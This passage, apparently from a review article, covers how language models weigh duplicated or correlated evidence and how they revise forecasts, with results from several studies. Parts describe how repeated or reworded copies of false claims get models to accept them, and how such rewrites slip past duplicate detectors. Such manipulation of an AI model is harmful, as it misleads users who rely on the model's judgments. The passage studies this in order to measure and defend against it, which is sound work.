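Opus and Sol followed the instruction in every problem, which made their estimates worse whenever the correlation was below 1. If the prior is 50% and six independent reports all say yes, the correct probability is 98%, but using only one report from each source gives 78%. In the problems with zero correlation, the sources were always right and each report had an independent chance of being wrong, so the third report from a source was as informative as the first.

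A model that follows the instruction exactly replaces its own error with the rule's. Opus and Sol had almost no error without the instruction, so it could only make their answers worse. Haiku's own error grew with the correlation while the rule's error shrank, so the instruction hurt Haiku at correlations of 0 and 0.3 and helped it at 0.6 and 1. At 0.6, the instruction worsened the answers of Opus and Sol even though it improved Haiku's.

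Checking whether a model obeys the instruction would not reveal any of this. When the reports were independent, Luna was the only one of the four models that the instruction helped, yet it gave the answer the rule requires in only 165 of 744 problems. In 164 of those, the required answer was the prior, which Luna tended to repeat anyway. The instruction helped because it moved Luna away from the prior in some of the other problems.

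Part of the damage comes from this particular rule, which discards a source's later reports even when they outvote the first. Counting each source's majority verdict once would have less than half the squared error of this rule when reports are independent, and no more error than this rule at any other correlation. Shao and colleagues also tried a note without rules or numbers, which explained that a copy adds nothing, that a different report from the same source may add something, and that the model should avoid counting too much or too little. The note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it also helped little. At a correlation of 1, it removed less than a tenth of Haiku's squared error, while the instruction to count once removed 97%.

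Haiku could write out some working even with its reasoning mode off, and its results depended on this. In a later run, Shao and colleagues told it to write only the answer. Its average output fell from 189 tokens to 15, and its nearly exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The runs took place at different times, so the restriction may not explain the whole drop. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B (2024) and Gemma 3 27B (2025), worked under the same restriction. When three reports from one source were certain to agree, and so were together worth only one, Qwen weighted them as 3.4 independent reports and Gemma as 5.5.

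### Reprinted news stories

News articles don't come with a stated correlation between them. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy from another outlet. Most of these were agency stories, syndicated pieces, or articles shared between papers with the same owner. Newspaper readers may recognise an agency story, but a program that collects articles for a language model may present ten reprints as ten separate reports.

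The researchers asked four models whether false claims about invented people were true. They used two small models from 2024, Llama 3.2 3B and phi4, and two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All gave short answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning can't be turned off, ran at its smallest reasoning setting. The models knew nothing about the people and accepted true claims about them at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the figures measure how readily they believed a report, not how well they detected lies. The table gives the percentage of the 80 false claims that each model accepted.

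| Model | 1 report | 3 copies, 3 outlets | 10 copies, 10 outlets | 3 copies, 1 outlet | 3 different wordings | 3 copies with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 44 | 0 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 | 21 | 90 | 50 | 62 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 85 | 61 | 100 | 0 |

Three copies of a report persuaded Llama and phi4 far more than one did. An outlet that reprints a story may have checked it first, which could justify some increase, but not one from 21% to 90%. Telling the two models that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference.

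Simple double counting doesn't explain their answers either. A forecaster who counted every copy as new confirmation would be more confident after ten copies than after three, but Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten. Prompt length doesn't explain phi4's drop, because it still accepted 93% when the researchers added seven unrelated reports to three copies. Llama also seems to have responded to the number of outlets rather than the number of reports, since three copies from one outlet had no effect on it.

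True-or-false answers can exaggerate a small change in probability, so Metales and colleagues repeated part of the test with "unsure" as a third option. The share of claims called true still rose between one report and three copies of it, from 33% to 96% for phi4 and from 11% to 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How Gemini 2.5 Pro used notes about shared origin

If three reports are reprints of one story, a model should treat them as one report. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that would mean accepting about 64% of the claims. With the note, it accepted none, and it also rejected every true claim about invented people. A table that listed the same wire story as the source of each report, without any instruction, had almost the same effect. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treated the note as a warning instead of using it to count sources.

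Other versions of the note support this interpretation. Gemini accepted all the claims when three reports had different wordings, but only 36% of them when a note described the reports as rewrites of one story, which is again below its figure for a single report. A false note that three identical copies were independent did not increase acceptance. Information about origin could therefore lower the model's belief but not raise it.

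The overshoot looks smaller when the model can answer that it is unsure. Gemini gave that answer for 89% of claims after one report and for 100% after three copies with the note, so three copies with the note had roughly the same effect as a single report. Some of the rejections in the true-or-false version may come from forcing a choice. The other models used the note less reliably. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 79% of claims after three copies with the note but only 20% after ten, although the note described the copies as one source in both cases.

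Statements about sources can also weaken evidence that isn't a copy. Shao and colleagues cite *Copies or Sources?*, an October 2026 study by Gao and others of how language models count restated reports. It found that statements about sources reduced the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. For a forecast near 50%, that is 1 to 3 percentage points, much less than the effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

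No note is needed if the copies are removed before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues used software that groups near-identical articles and passes only the earliest in each group to the model. They tested it on 15,084 real articles, to which they had added false claims and many copies of those claims. With the software, phi4's acceptance of the false claims fell from around 60% to 9%, and Llama's fell from a similar level to 7%. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama.

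Software that detects copies by comparing wording recognised none of the articles that three language models had rewritten, so anyone trying to mislead a model could evade it by rewording the copies. A check of how many names and figures were new caught between 81% and 91% of those rewrites, but only 17% of real articles in which journalists had reworked the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own. Bara found a similar weakness in a program that grouped reports by similarity. Changing how similar the reports looked changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while quadrupling the number of underlying memos changed it by 0.04.

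### Two papers from one clinical trial

A large clinical trial often leads to several papers. A later one may cover a subgroup or a longer period, but it describes the same patients and shares any flaw in how the trial was run. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat such papers as separate studies.

One of the claims is that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines. The model first sees the main report of a trial called STRIVE. In one task, it also sees a later analysis of STRIVE and a paper on a separate trial, ARISE, and has to say which of the two is independent of the main report. In the other task, a fresh copy of the model sees the main report with only one of those two papers. It then assesses the evidence as a whole and marks whether the second paper is independent corroboration.

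In the first task, GPT-5.5, a 2026 model run at a medium reasoning setting, chose the independent trial in all ten attempts for each of three medical topics. In the second task, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts for each topic. But in all 45 control runs, which included exact repeats, it treated the evidence as duplicated or unchanged. Two small open models from 2025, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-8B, answered without a reasoning mode and showed the same difference between the two tasks on the topics where they gave usable answers to both.

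The gap partly reflects a difference between the tasks. Choosing between two papers draws attention to their origin and provides a contrast, while in the second task the model has to consider the paper's origin without prompting. The researchers also recorded how the model marked a form and did not measure its probabilities. A follow-up paper can legitimately strengthen a claim, so GPT-5.5 may have mislabelled the paper without giving it much extra weight. The results hardly varied between attempts, but they come from only three topics.

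Krishna and colleagues tested two further topics with trial identifiers and an instruction to combine papers by trial. GPT-5.5's false marks fell from four out of five to none on both topics, and it still credited the independent trials. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the instruction worked better than the note, perhaps because it explained what to do with papers from the same trial, while the note only said they were connected. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B (2025) gave the false mark every time, with or without the instruction.

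Other experiments have found that a model can identify a problem with its evidence without acting on it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) asks models how many of a source's earlier reports proved correct, and separately which of two claims the current evidence supports. Shao and colleagues conclude that recognising cues such as a source's track record does not ensure that a model uses them. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found an extreme case with logic puzzles. In one-word answers, Qwen3-8B (2025) correctly rejected 96% of the invalid solutions it was shown. When the researchers asked it to solve the puzzles and offered it the same solutions, it adopted 99.9% of those it had rejected.

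*Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) proposes that models are susceptible to redundant information because they neither monitor where it comes from nor correct for it. This result complicates that theory. GPT-5.5 could identify the origin of a paper when asked, so its difficulty was in correcting for redundancy.

### Exact repeats that models mostly ignore

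Kawada and Kellis also tested what happens when the same suggestion arrives twice. They gave arithmetic problems to nine open models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, released between 2024 and 2026. A calculator or a user proposed an answer, which could be wrong. The researchers read the models' probabilities from the answer tokens, with no reasoning step. In some runs a second message followed, either the same calculator message again or one from the other source proposing the same answer.

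The models gave little weight to the identical repeat. They gave more weight to a second message from the other source, but still less than they had given the first.

A smaller effect for the second message doesn't by itself show that a model is allowing for a shared source. Kawada and Kellis fitted an equation much like Grether's, and the models' weight on their prior, *a*, was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose *a* is 1/2, the model starts at even odds and each message adds 2 to the log-odds. The first message takes the model from 50% to 88%. When the second arrives, the model halves its log-odds from 2 to 1 and adds 2, which makes 3, or 95%. The second message has raised the log-odds half as much as the first, without any adjustment for a shared source. A coherent forecaster who considered the messages independent would reach 4, or 98%.

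Base-rate neglect can therefore look like sensible caution about repeated evidence. Repeating an identical message is a more informative test, because the equation predicts the same discount for it as for a different message of equal strength. The models discounted the identical message much more than the different one, so they must have reacted to the repetition itself.

### Why the results differ

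These models mostly discounted an exact repeat, while three copies of a news story persuaded phi4 and Llama 3.2 much more than one copy did. The different outlet names on the copies probably explain much of the difference. Kawada and Kellis repeated one tool's message within a single prompt, whereas Metales and colleagues attributed each copy to a different outlet. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama also discounted the extra copies. phi4 did not, so the names can't explain all of the difference.

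The correct response to paraphrases depends on what the prompt says about their origin. Separate journalists rarely write identical articles, so different wording is some evidence of separate reporting. Gemini 2.5 Pro's greater trust in three different wordings than in three copies is therefore not clearly a mistake until a note describes the articles as rewrites. In another test, Shao and colleagues replaced one report with a copy or paraphrase of another report, or with a new report from the same source, and the prompt identified the replacement's origin. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol treated the copy and the paraphrase almost identically and gave the new report exactly the correct weight.

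Several reports from one source, each with fresh errors, are harder to handle because the later ones should count only in part. Opus and Sol solved these problems when the prompt supplied every probability. In an exploratory run, Shao and colleagues replaced the numerical correlation with one of four verbal levels and left out the sources' error rates. The share of answers that matched the exact posterior fell from 100% to 32% for Opus and 44% for Sol. Many of the other answers may have been reasonable, since a verbal level doesn't determine a single correct answer. For example, at the level where the exact weight for three agreeing reports was 1.70, Opus gave them 1.86, which is still a substantial discount.

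GPT-5.5 was given even less information when it judged the medical papers. It had to decide for itself that the overlap between them mattered, and it had no figure for how much. Reasoning was on in both studies, so it can't explain why Opus and Sol succeeded where GPT-5.5 failed. The models and measurements also differed, but the contrast fits the results from ProteinWorld, where recent models with reasoning combined stated likelihoods almost perfectly. Correcting for double counting is the same kind of calculation when the correlation is stated. In ordinary documents, the model first has to notice the dependence and estimate its size.

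A developer who doesn't know the correlation can still test whether an instruction about repeated sources helps. Shao and colleagues suggest running the model with and without the instruction on past questions with known outcomes, then comparing the Brier scores. Random outcomes make this comparison noisier than one against exact posteriors, so it needs more questions. The developer also has to repeat it whenever the model or the prompt's wording changes.

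## Forecasts of real events as news comes in

Nobody knows the correct probability that a government will fall this year, either before or after a minister resigns. The outcome eventually becomes known, but a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecaster revised correctly. When the first analyst predicts that the factory will close, the forecaster should go from 20% to 43%. There is still a 57% chance that the factory stays open, and in that case the correct revision gets a worse Brier score (0.18) than staying at 20% would have (0.04). Better forecasters reliably get better scores only over many questions.

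Researchers therefore use substitutes for the correct posterior. Some compare a model's revisions with those of a human crowd. Others test whether the model's earlier probabilities predict its revisions, or whether its forecasts of related events are consistent with each other.

### Comparing a model with a crowd

Metaculus is a website where people post probabilities for future events. It combines them into a community forecast that changes as people revise. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025; revised 2026) presents a test called EvolveCast, which consists of 1,613 pairs of a yes-or-no Metaculus question and a news item. To find the news items, the researchers treated each new comment under a question as a sign that something had happened, searched for articles from the week before the comment, and kept the article most similar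 to it.

A model forecast each question twice, in separate prompts. One prompt gave the question's date and no news, and the other gave the article's date, title and headline. The researchers then checked whether the model's probability had risen, fallen or not changed, and whether the crowd's had done the same.

They tested three small reasoning models that DeepSeek released in early 2025, along with ordinary 2024 models from the same Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The prompts encouraged all the models to think before answering. The table shows the percentage of forecast updates that went in the same direction as the crowd's.

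| Family and size | Ordinary model, latest news item | Reasoning model, latest news item | Reasoning model, all news so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 24 | 25 | 26 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 22 | 34 | 30 |

Guessing at random among the three directions would match the crowd a third of the time, so even the best of these results is barely better than chance. When the researchers asked only which way the news should move the forecast, agreement with the crowd rose to 47% for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 49% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Giving the larger model the whole series of news items lowered its agreement to 44%.

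Part of the gap between 34% and 49% probably comes from the answer scale. The models gave their probabilities as whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted any change as a movement. A model could not report a rise from 50% to 54% after weak news, and if it stayed at 50%, it lost the point when the crowd's forecast had risen slightly. The researchers also gave the lowest possible score to answers in an invalid format, which small models produce more often.

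Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models' shifts were too small. The two larger reasoning models favoured "still" when asked only for a direction, which supports this. But the main measure of size, the squared difference between the model's shift and the crowd's, is the same whether the model's shift is ten points too small or ten points too large. The researchers also put the crowd's probabilities, but not the models', through a formula that leaves 50% unchanged and turns 90% into 70% and 100% into 73%. This shrinks the crowd's movements above 50%, so a model's shift there could be much smaller than the crowd's real shift and still appear to match it.

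The crowd's shift also reflects everything that happened between the question's date and the article's date, while the model is given only one headline. The passage of time alone can lower the crowd's forecast, since the chance that something will happen by December usually falls each week that it doesn't. A model that weighs the headline correctly may therefore change its forecast less than the crowd does.

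Giving the models the whole series of news should have narrowed this gap. It did not help, which is better evidence of a weakness in the models. Another version of the prompt included the crowd's own forecast for that day. The models could have matched the direction of every large movement by copying that forecast, but agreement did not improve. Models this small seem to have had trouble using any of the added information, so these results are a poor guide to the much larger models that people now use for forecasting.

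A crowd may also be slow to update. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) describes forecasters who know where the evidence points but are reluctant to move far from their last forecast, a habit the economist William Nordhaus discussed. Suppose the evidence justifies a jump from 40% to 60%, but the crowd moves to 50% on the first day and 55% on the second. A model that went straight to 60% on the first day would appear to have moved twice as far as it should. Market prices can lag too. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) found that prices in live sports betting on the exchange Kalshi responded strongly but incompletely to events in the game. It measured price changes over single minutes, so it doesn't show that prices lag by days.

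### Predicting a revision from the forecast before it

A test of predictability needs no crowd. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, introduced the slope that Akke and colleagues later corrected for noise and applied to laboratory searches. They fit a line across many questions:

revision = *M* × earlier probability + constant

The slope *M* is zero for a coherent forecaster, and He and colleagues call a positive slope *belief entrenchment*.

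They applied the score to changes in probability during a model's reasoning, with no news arriving. Six models from 2024 and 2025 worked through questions step by step or debated copies of themselves. DeepSeek R1 was the only one trained specifically as a reasoning model. The questions came from forecasting sites, from r/ChangeMyView (a forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions) and from academic peer review, where the task was to decide whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o judged each step by assigning a probability after it.

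The table shows the slope per step for step-by-step reasoning. The last two columns come from forecasting runs in which the model was prompted either to doubt its earlier opinion or to argue only for it.

| Model | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Peer review | Forecasting, told to doubt | Forecasting, told to defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.045 |
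| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 | 0.035 | 0.076 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 | 0.007 | 0.034 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 | 0.013 | 0.074 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.028 | 0.052 |

Across all three kinds of prompt, 51 of the 54 slopes for step-by-step reasoning were positive. They averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for ChangeMyView and 0.086 for peer review. With a slope of 0.037, the gap between a question at 80% and one at 20% grows from 60 points to about 62 in one step, and would reach 86 after ten steps if the slope stayed the same. In debates about forecasting questions, no slope differed significantly from zero.

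### What else can move the slope

The noise that Akke and colleagues corrected for pushes the slope down. Suppose that a model's real opinions never change, that they vary across questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, and that each reading has an independent error of 5 points. The expected slope is then

−5² / (25² + 5²) = −0.04

That is enough to hide a true slope as large as the forecasting average. So noise can't explain the positive slopes, which may be underestimates.

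A hedged opening raises the slope. People often begin an answer by listing considerations on both sides, and models have learned to do the same. Suppose a model holds steady opinions of 80% on one question and 20% on another, but its opening remarks suggest 65% and 35%. The probabilities then appear to move 15 points outward, which gives a slope of 1 although the model's opinions never changed. Much less hedging than this would be enough to produce the slopes that He and colleagues found. If a judge reads 79% and then 80% on one question, and 21% and then 20% on the other, the slope is about 0.03.

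The judge's instructions make this more likely. He and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as an independent observer and record its own belief before the reasoning began and after each step. The score may therefore partly measure how GPT-4o reacts to one-sided arguments. As a check, two people each rated the same reasoning for about 20 questions, and their ratings had correlations of 0.88 and 0.72 with GPT-4o's. But these correlations could be high even if GPT-4o placed every early step too close to 50%.

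The score also does not detect some failures at all. A forecaster who never updates would pass, as on any test of the martingale property. A forecaster who adds five percentage points at every step would also pass, because the constant in the equation absorbs a drift that is the same for every question.

He and colleagues defend the score by showing that it predicts accuracy. In step-by-step forecasting, combinations of model and prompt with a slope near zero had Brier scores slightly below 0.25, the result of always answering 50%. Those with slopes around 0.04 did worse than this baseline. The relation remained when the researchers accounted for differences between models, prompts, question types and reasoning methods. For peer review, the paper reports a link between the score and accuracy in its results section but no link in its limitations section.

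The link may depend on how weak these forecasters were. If a forecaster has no idea which way an even question will go, moving from 60% to 80% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.26 to 0.34. Entrenchment hurts such a forecaster because any movement away from 50% does. For a skilled forecaster who starts out too cautious, the same movement would improve the score. The slope is therefore more useful as a warning sign than as a measure of quality.

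Entrenchment is compatible with the over-reaction that Akke and colleagues found in newer models, because He and colleagues gave their models no new evidence. A model could grow more confident in an opinion as it reasons and still give too much weight to the next piece of evidence.

### Whether forecasts of related events fit together

Forecasts can also be checked for logical consistency with one another, without a crowd or a series of revisions. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten such checks on older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. They tested models with and without step-by-step reasoning and asked each question separately. To put all the checks on one scale, they calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against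 the inconsistent forecasts.

The check most relevant to updating uses a conditional probability:

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

If a model gives a 24% chance that the factory's owner stops hiring and a 50% chance that the factory closes if that happens, it should give a 12% chance to both happening. If it then learns that hiring has stopped, it should change its forecast of closure to 50%. A model whose forecasts fail the multiplication check has no consistent plan for updating, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will follow its plan when the news arrives.

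Across the forecasters tested, violations of this check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on 242 questions from forecasting sites and at 0.71 on questions that the researchers generated from news articles. The 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations in the study, so it probably overstates the relationship. But a three-event version of the check also gave correlations of about 0.7 or more on both sets. Better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, which explains some of the correlation. General ability doesn't seem to explain all of it, because error rates on the knowledge test MMLU correlated with the Brier score at only 0.55 and 0.38.

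Another check, which tests the martingale property for a single piece of evidence, was a much less reliable guide to accuracy. Under the profit measure, its correlations were 0.20 on the site questions and −0.11 on the news questions.

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes this check and six of the other nine. That forecaster fails the conditional check, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%. This may be partly why the conditional check tracks accuracy better, since a model must distinguish between events to pass it.

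Consistency correlated with accuracy, but Paleka and colleagues found that enforcing consistency did not reliably make forecasts more accurate. Their system asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its answers to make them more consistent with each other. The answers improved on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, November 2026) had more success by using the reasons behind the forecasts. The researchers started with GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, which searched the web and wrote a brief explanation with each probability. For every question, another model wrote related ones, such as questions about the opposite outcome or a stricter version of the event. GPT-5.1 forecast them all separately. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with its reasoning mode off, then read the whole group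 of forecasts and explanations and revised the probability for each question. The researchers had trained it to be accurate and consistent without moving far from the original forecasts.

The explanations matter because logic alone can't identify the mistaken forecast. Suppose GPT-5.1 gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction, but if the 40% was right, the change makes that forecast worse. The explanations may show that GPT-5.1 used recent polls for one forecast and overlooked them for the other.

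The table shows changes in the Brier score relative to GPT-5.1's original 0.152, on questions from the ForecastBench test.

| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained model that reads forecasts and explanations | −9.3% |
| The same method without the explanations | −2.7% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts of the same question | −6.6% |
| Smallest adjustment that removes every contradiction | −2.8% |
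| Untrained model asked to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% |

The trained model also reduced the three measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. The untrained model and the smallest adjustment both removed contradictions completely, but the untrained model's forecasts got worse, so here too perfect consistency does not indicate accuracy. The trained model's advantage over the average of ten forecasts is fairly small, and some of it may come from training on real outcomes rather than from reconciliation.

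The forecasts in each group are all made on the same day. A system's forecasts could therefore be consistent with one another on Monday and again on Tuesday, but still change too much between the two days.

### Frontier models that return to the same question

Tests from 2026 track larger models' forecasts over weeks or months. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket that began and ended between March and May 2026. Twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, forecast each event, usually on three or four dates. They could search news published up to each forecast date, run code and reason between searches. Most events had more than two possible outcomes, so the Brier score here sums the squared errors over all outcomes and can reach 2.

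The models' average score was 0.670 for forecasts made in the opening third of an event and improved to 0.606 by the final third, but it stayed near 0.77 when they had no access to news. Scores improved by 0.071 per step in the quarter of steps with the most new evidence, compared with 0.007 in the quarter with the least. So these models responded to news, on average in the right direction.

The market improved more, from 0.597 to 0.438, so the models' gain was only 40% as large. The models may have under-reacted, but traders may also have had information missing from the news archive, and the researchers favoured dates on which the market had moved.

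In this version of the test, the models forecast afresh at each date without seeing their previous forecast. In another version, they received a notebook with their last assessment, the supporting evidence and the open questions. A coherent forecaster should do about equally well in both versions if the same evidence is available. The notebook improved the scores of six models and worsened those of the other six. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the best forecaster of the twelve, the scores differed by only 0.001 when both versions produced a usable answer. In contrast, seeing its own answer strongly affected Gemma 3 12B's later confidence.

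In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) found more signs of inertia when agents managed many questions at once. Each agent forecast 330 questions as news from January to March 2026 was replayed, and decided every day which forecasts to revise. The agents wrote their own list of possible answers, which made high accuracy difficult. GPT-5.5 did best, at its highest reasoning setting.

| What GPT-5.5 could use | Correct top answers |
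|---|---|
| No news after the start | 17.9% |
| Daily news, revising earlier forecasts | 24.8% |
| All news up to the day before the outcome, each question asked afresh | 31.2% |

When GPT-5.5 revised its forecasts daily, it got about half as much benefit from the same news as when it answered afresh. Answering afresh also let it concentrate on one question at a time, so the difference doesn't measure only its attachment to old forecasts. An agent with hundreds of open questions can miss an article entirely, rather than read it and give it too little weight. Two of the other models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus, made forecasts only on the opening day and then skipped ahead, until the researchers added instructions to update.

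In another experiment, Goel and colleagues started every agent with the poor initial forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest of the five. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved these forecasts by similar amounts. Although the agents saw their results when questions resolved, none reached the score it would have had for making no predictions. GPT-5.5 did far better when it started with its own forecasts. This is good evidence that the inherited forecasts held the agents back, either because the agents trusted them or because they didn't get round to replacing them.

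Memory had mixed effects in the same simulation. The researchers saw agents treat explanations they had written earlier as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. But all three models tested without the ability to write notes did worse than they did with it. When a search turned up only weak or old material, agents with notes often kept a sensible earlier probability, while those without notes reasoned from scratch and changed their probability too much.

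Forecasts can also change within a single research session. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) recorded the probabilities that a trained agent, DeepForecaster, gave as it gathered information. On 229 ForecastBench questions, one version's average Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160 between its first and last recorded beliefs, with little change in the last quarter of the session. Greater confidence did not always bring better forecasts. It should for a well-calibrated forecaster, whose expected Brier score at probability *p*, *p*(1 − *p*), falls as *p* moves away from 50%.

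These results don't show that the updates were coherent, because a forecaster can become more accurate while moving its probabilities too much or too little each time. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) presents another such agent, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, and warns that the agent's step-by-step updates may not be consistent in the Bayesian sense.

The Forecast-Dojo records would allow a better test, because Ye and colleagues ran every forecast four times. An analyst could use the earlier probability from one run to predict the revision in another. A random error in the first run's probability would not affect the second run's revision, so it couldn't make a coherent model appear to over-react. The analyst would also need to restore the events that the researchers dropped because the market already gave the right answer a probability near 100%. Without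 those events, confident forecasts turn out wrong unusually often, and even a coherent forecaster's high probabilities would tend to fall.

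## What incoherent updating costs people who rely on AI advice

Suppose an investor owns shares in the company that runs the factory. Selling now saves $30,000 if the factory closes but gives up $70,000 in gains if it stays open. If *p* is the probability of closure, selling makes sense when

*p* × 30,000 > (1 − *p*) × 70,000

which means when *p* is above 70%. The investor asks an AI adviser for the probability after each analyst's prediction. This adviser gives the prior half its proper weight at every update (*a* = 1/2 in Grether's equation), which is milder than most of the base-rate neglect in Li and Rui's results for vivid descriptions.

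| Predictions, in order | Coherent adviser | Adviser that halves the prior's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Closes, closes, stays open | 43%, 69%, 53%: never sell | 60%, 79%, 49%: sell, then buy back |
| Stays open, closes, closes | 11%, 27%, 53%: never sell | 20%, 60%, 79%: sell |

After all three predictions, the investor with the faulty adviser still owns the shares if the predictions came in one order and has sold them if they came in the other. The correct probability is 53% either way. Selling gives up 0.47 × $70,000 and avoids losing 0.53 × $30,000, so it loses about $17,000 on average. In general, the cost of a wrong action is the gap between the correct probability and the threshold (here 17 points) times the total at stake (here $100,000).

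Coherent advice can also lead a client to act differently along the way, depending on the order of the evidence. With a threshold of 60%, the coherent adviser's client would also sell after two predictions of closure and buy back after the third, but would never sell if the predictions came in the other order. That is reasonable, because the client has different evidence after two predictions in each order, and only decisions based on the same evidence have to match. With a threshold of 90%, the faulty adviser would do no harm.

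Medical cases give some idea of how often the order of evidence changes a decision. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) shuffled the early findings in each case, kept the later ones in order and let models decide when to give a diagnosis. This changed 29% to 53% of final outcomes, depending on the model. Those figures include runs that ended early, so some pairs of runs had different evidence. Among pairs that had received the same findings by a set point, 6% to 21% still ended differently. This range excludes Qwen3-8B (2025), which usually answered too soon to be compared.

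The paper describes the models' probabilities at that point as similar. The average difference, on a symmetric measure related to KL divergence, was between 0.009 and 0.044. For two diagnoses near even odds, those values correspond to gaps of roughly 11 and 25 percentage points, which could easily change a decision.

Order can also affect how much evidence a model sees before it answers. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) moved the laboratory results to different points in 249 cases. Models often answered as soon as they received these results, even when instructed to wait. In fields such as dermatology and neurology, which depend less on laboratory tests, these early answers were wrong much more often.

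### Acting on the next revision

If an AI adviser's revisions are predictable, an investor who relies on it should act on the next one before it arrives. Suppose the adviser says 60% today, and after past rises like today's, its forecast has gone up another 12 points on average within a week. If its later forecasts have been well calibrated, the investor's own probability should already be 72%, because that is the average of the forecasts the adviser may give next week. An investor who plans to sell at 70% should therefore sell now, since waiting for the adviser to reach 70% would mean selling a week late.

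A predictable fall calls for the opposite correction. If the adviser's forecast jumps to 79%, and it usually falls by 10 points after such jumps, the investor should treat it as 69% and keep the shares. Akke and colleagues found this kind of over-reaction in models searching for better chemical reactions.

Either correction requires a record of many past forecasts, which a company may have but a patient asking about one illness does not. The record also has to show that the later forecasts were better, because predictable revisions may make forecasts worse.

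### Persuasion without false statements

The people who supply evidence often have an interest in the decision. With the same three genuine predictions, the factory's owner could bring the faulty adviser's estimate to 49% by sending the optimistic one last, while a trader betting against the company could bring it to 79% by sending the optimistic one first.

Economists have studied how much a sender can gain this way. As Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, explain, releasing information in stages gains a sender nothing against someone who follows Bayes' rule, because a single release can produce the same spread of beliefs. They then consider a conservative receiver who moves only part of the way, in percentage points, from the current probability to the correct new one. (Unlike conservatism in Grether's equation, this version causes order effects.)

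Suppose a lender thinks a company is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and always moves halfway to the probability the evidence supports. The company then publishes an audit that settles the question. A bad audit lowers the lender's probability that the company is sound to 25%, and a good one raises it to 75%. The company stays quiet after a bad audit but republishes a good one, which raises the probability to 87.5%. The lender's probability now averages about 56% across the two cases, up from 50%, and endless repetition would raise the average to 62.5%. A coherent lender would go to 0% or 100% after the first audit and would not move when it was repeated.

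Senders have even more power over a receiver who treats related reports as independent. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, shows that a sender with enough reports can lead such a receiver to almost any belief. In their example, a question has two equally likely answers, and the sender wants the receiver to give the wrong one a probability of at least two-thirds. With one report, the sender can succeed a third of the time.

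With ten reports, each right 60% of the time, the sender can lead the receiver to favour the wrong answer two-thirds of the time. The sender makes all ten reports right in a third of cases, and four right and six wrong in the rest. Each report is then still right 60% of the time (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4), just as the receiver believes. But when the reports split six to four, a receiver who treats them as independent puts the odds of the wrong answer at 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. Someone who knew the arrangement would know that the minority is right whenever the reports split.

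Levy and colleagues describe this as a worst case, because the sender has to control how all the reports fit together. Sending copies takes much less effort. Three reprints of one news story were enough to persuade some small language models.

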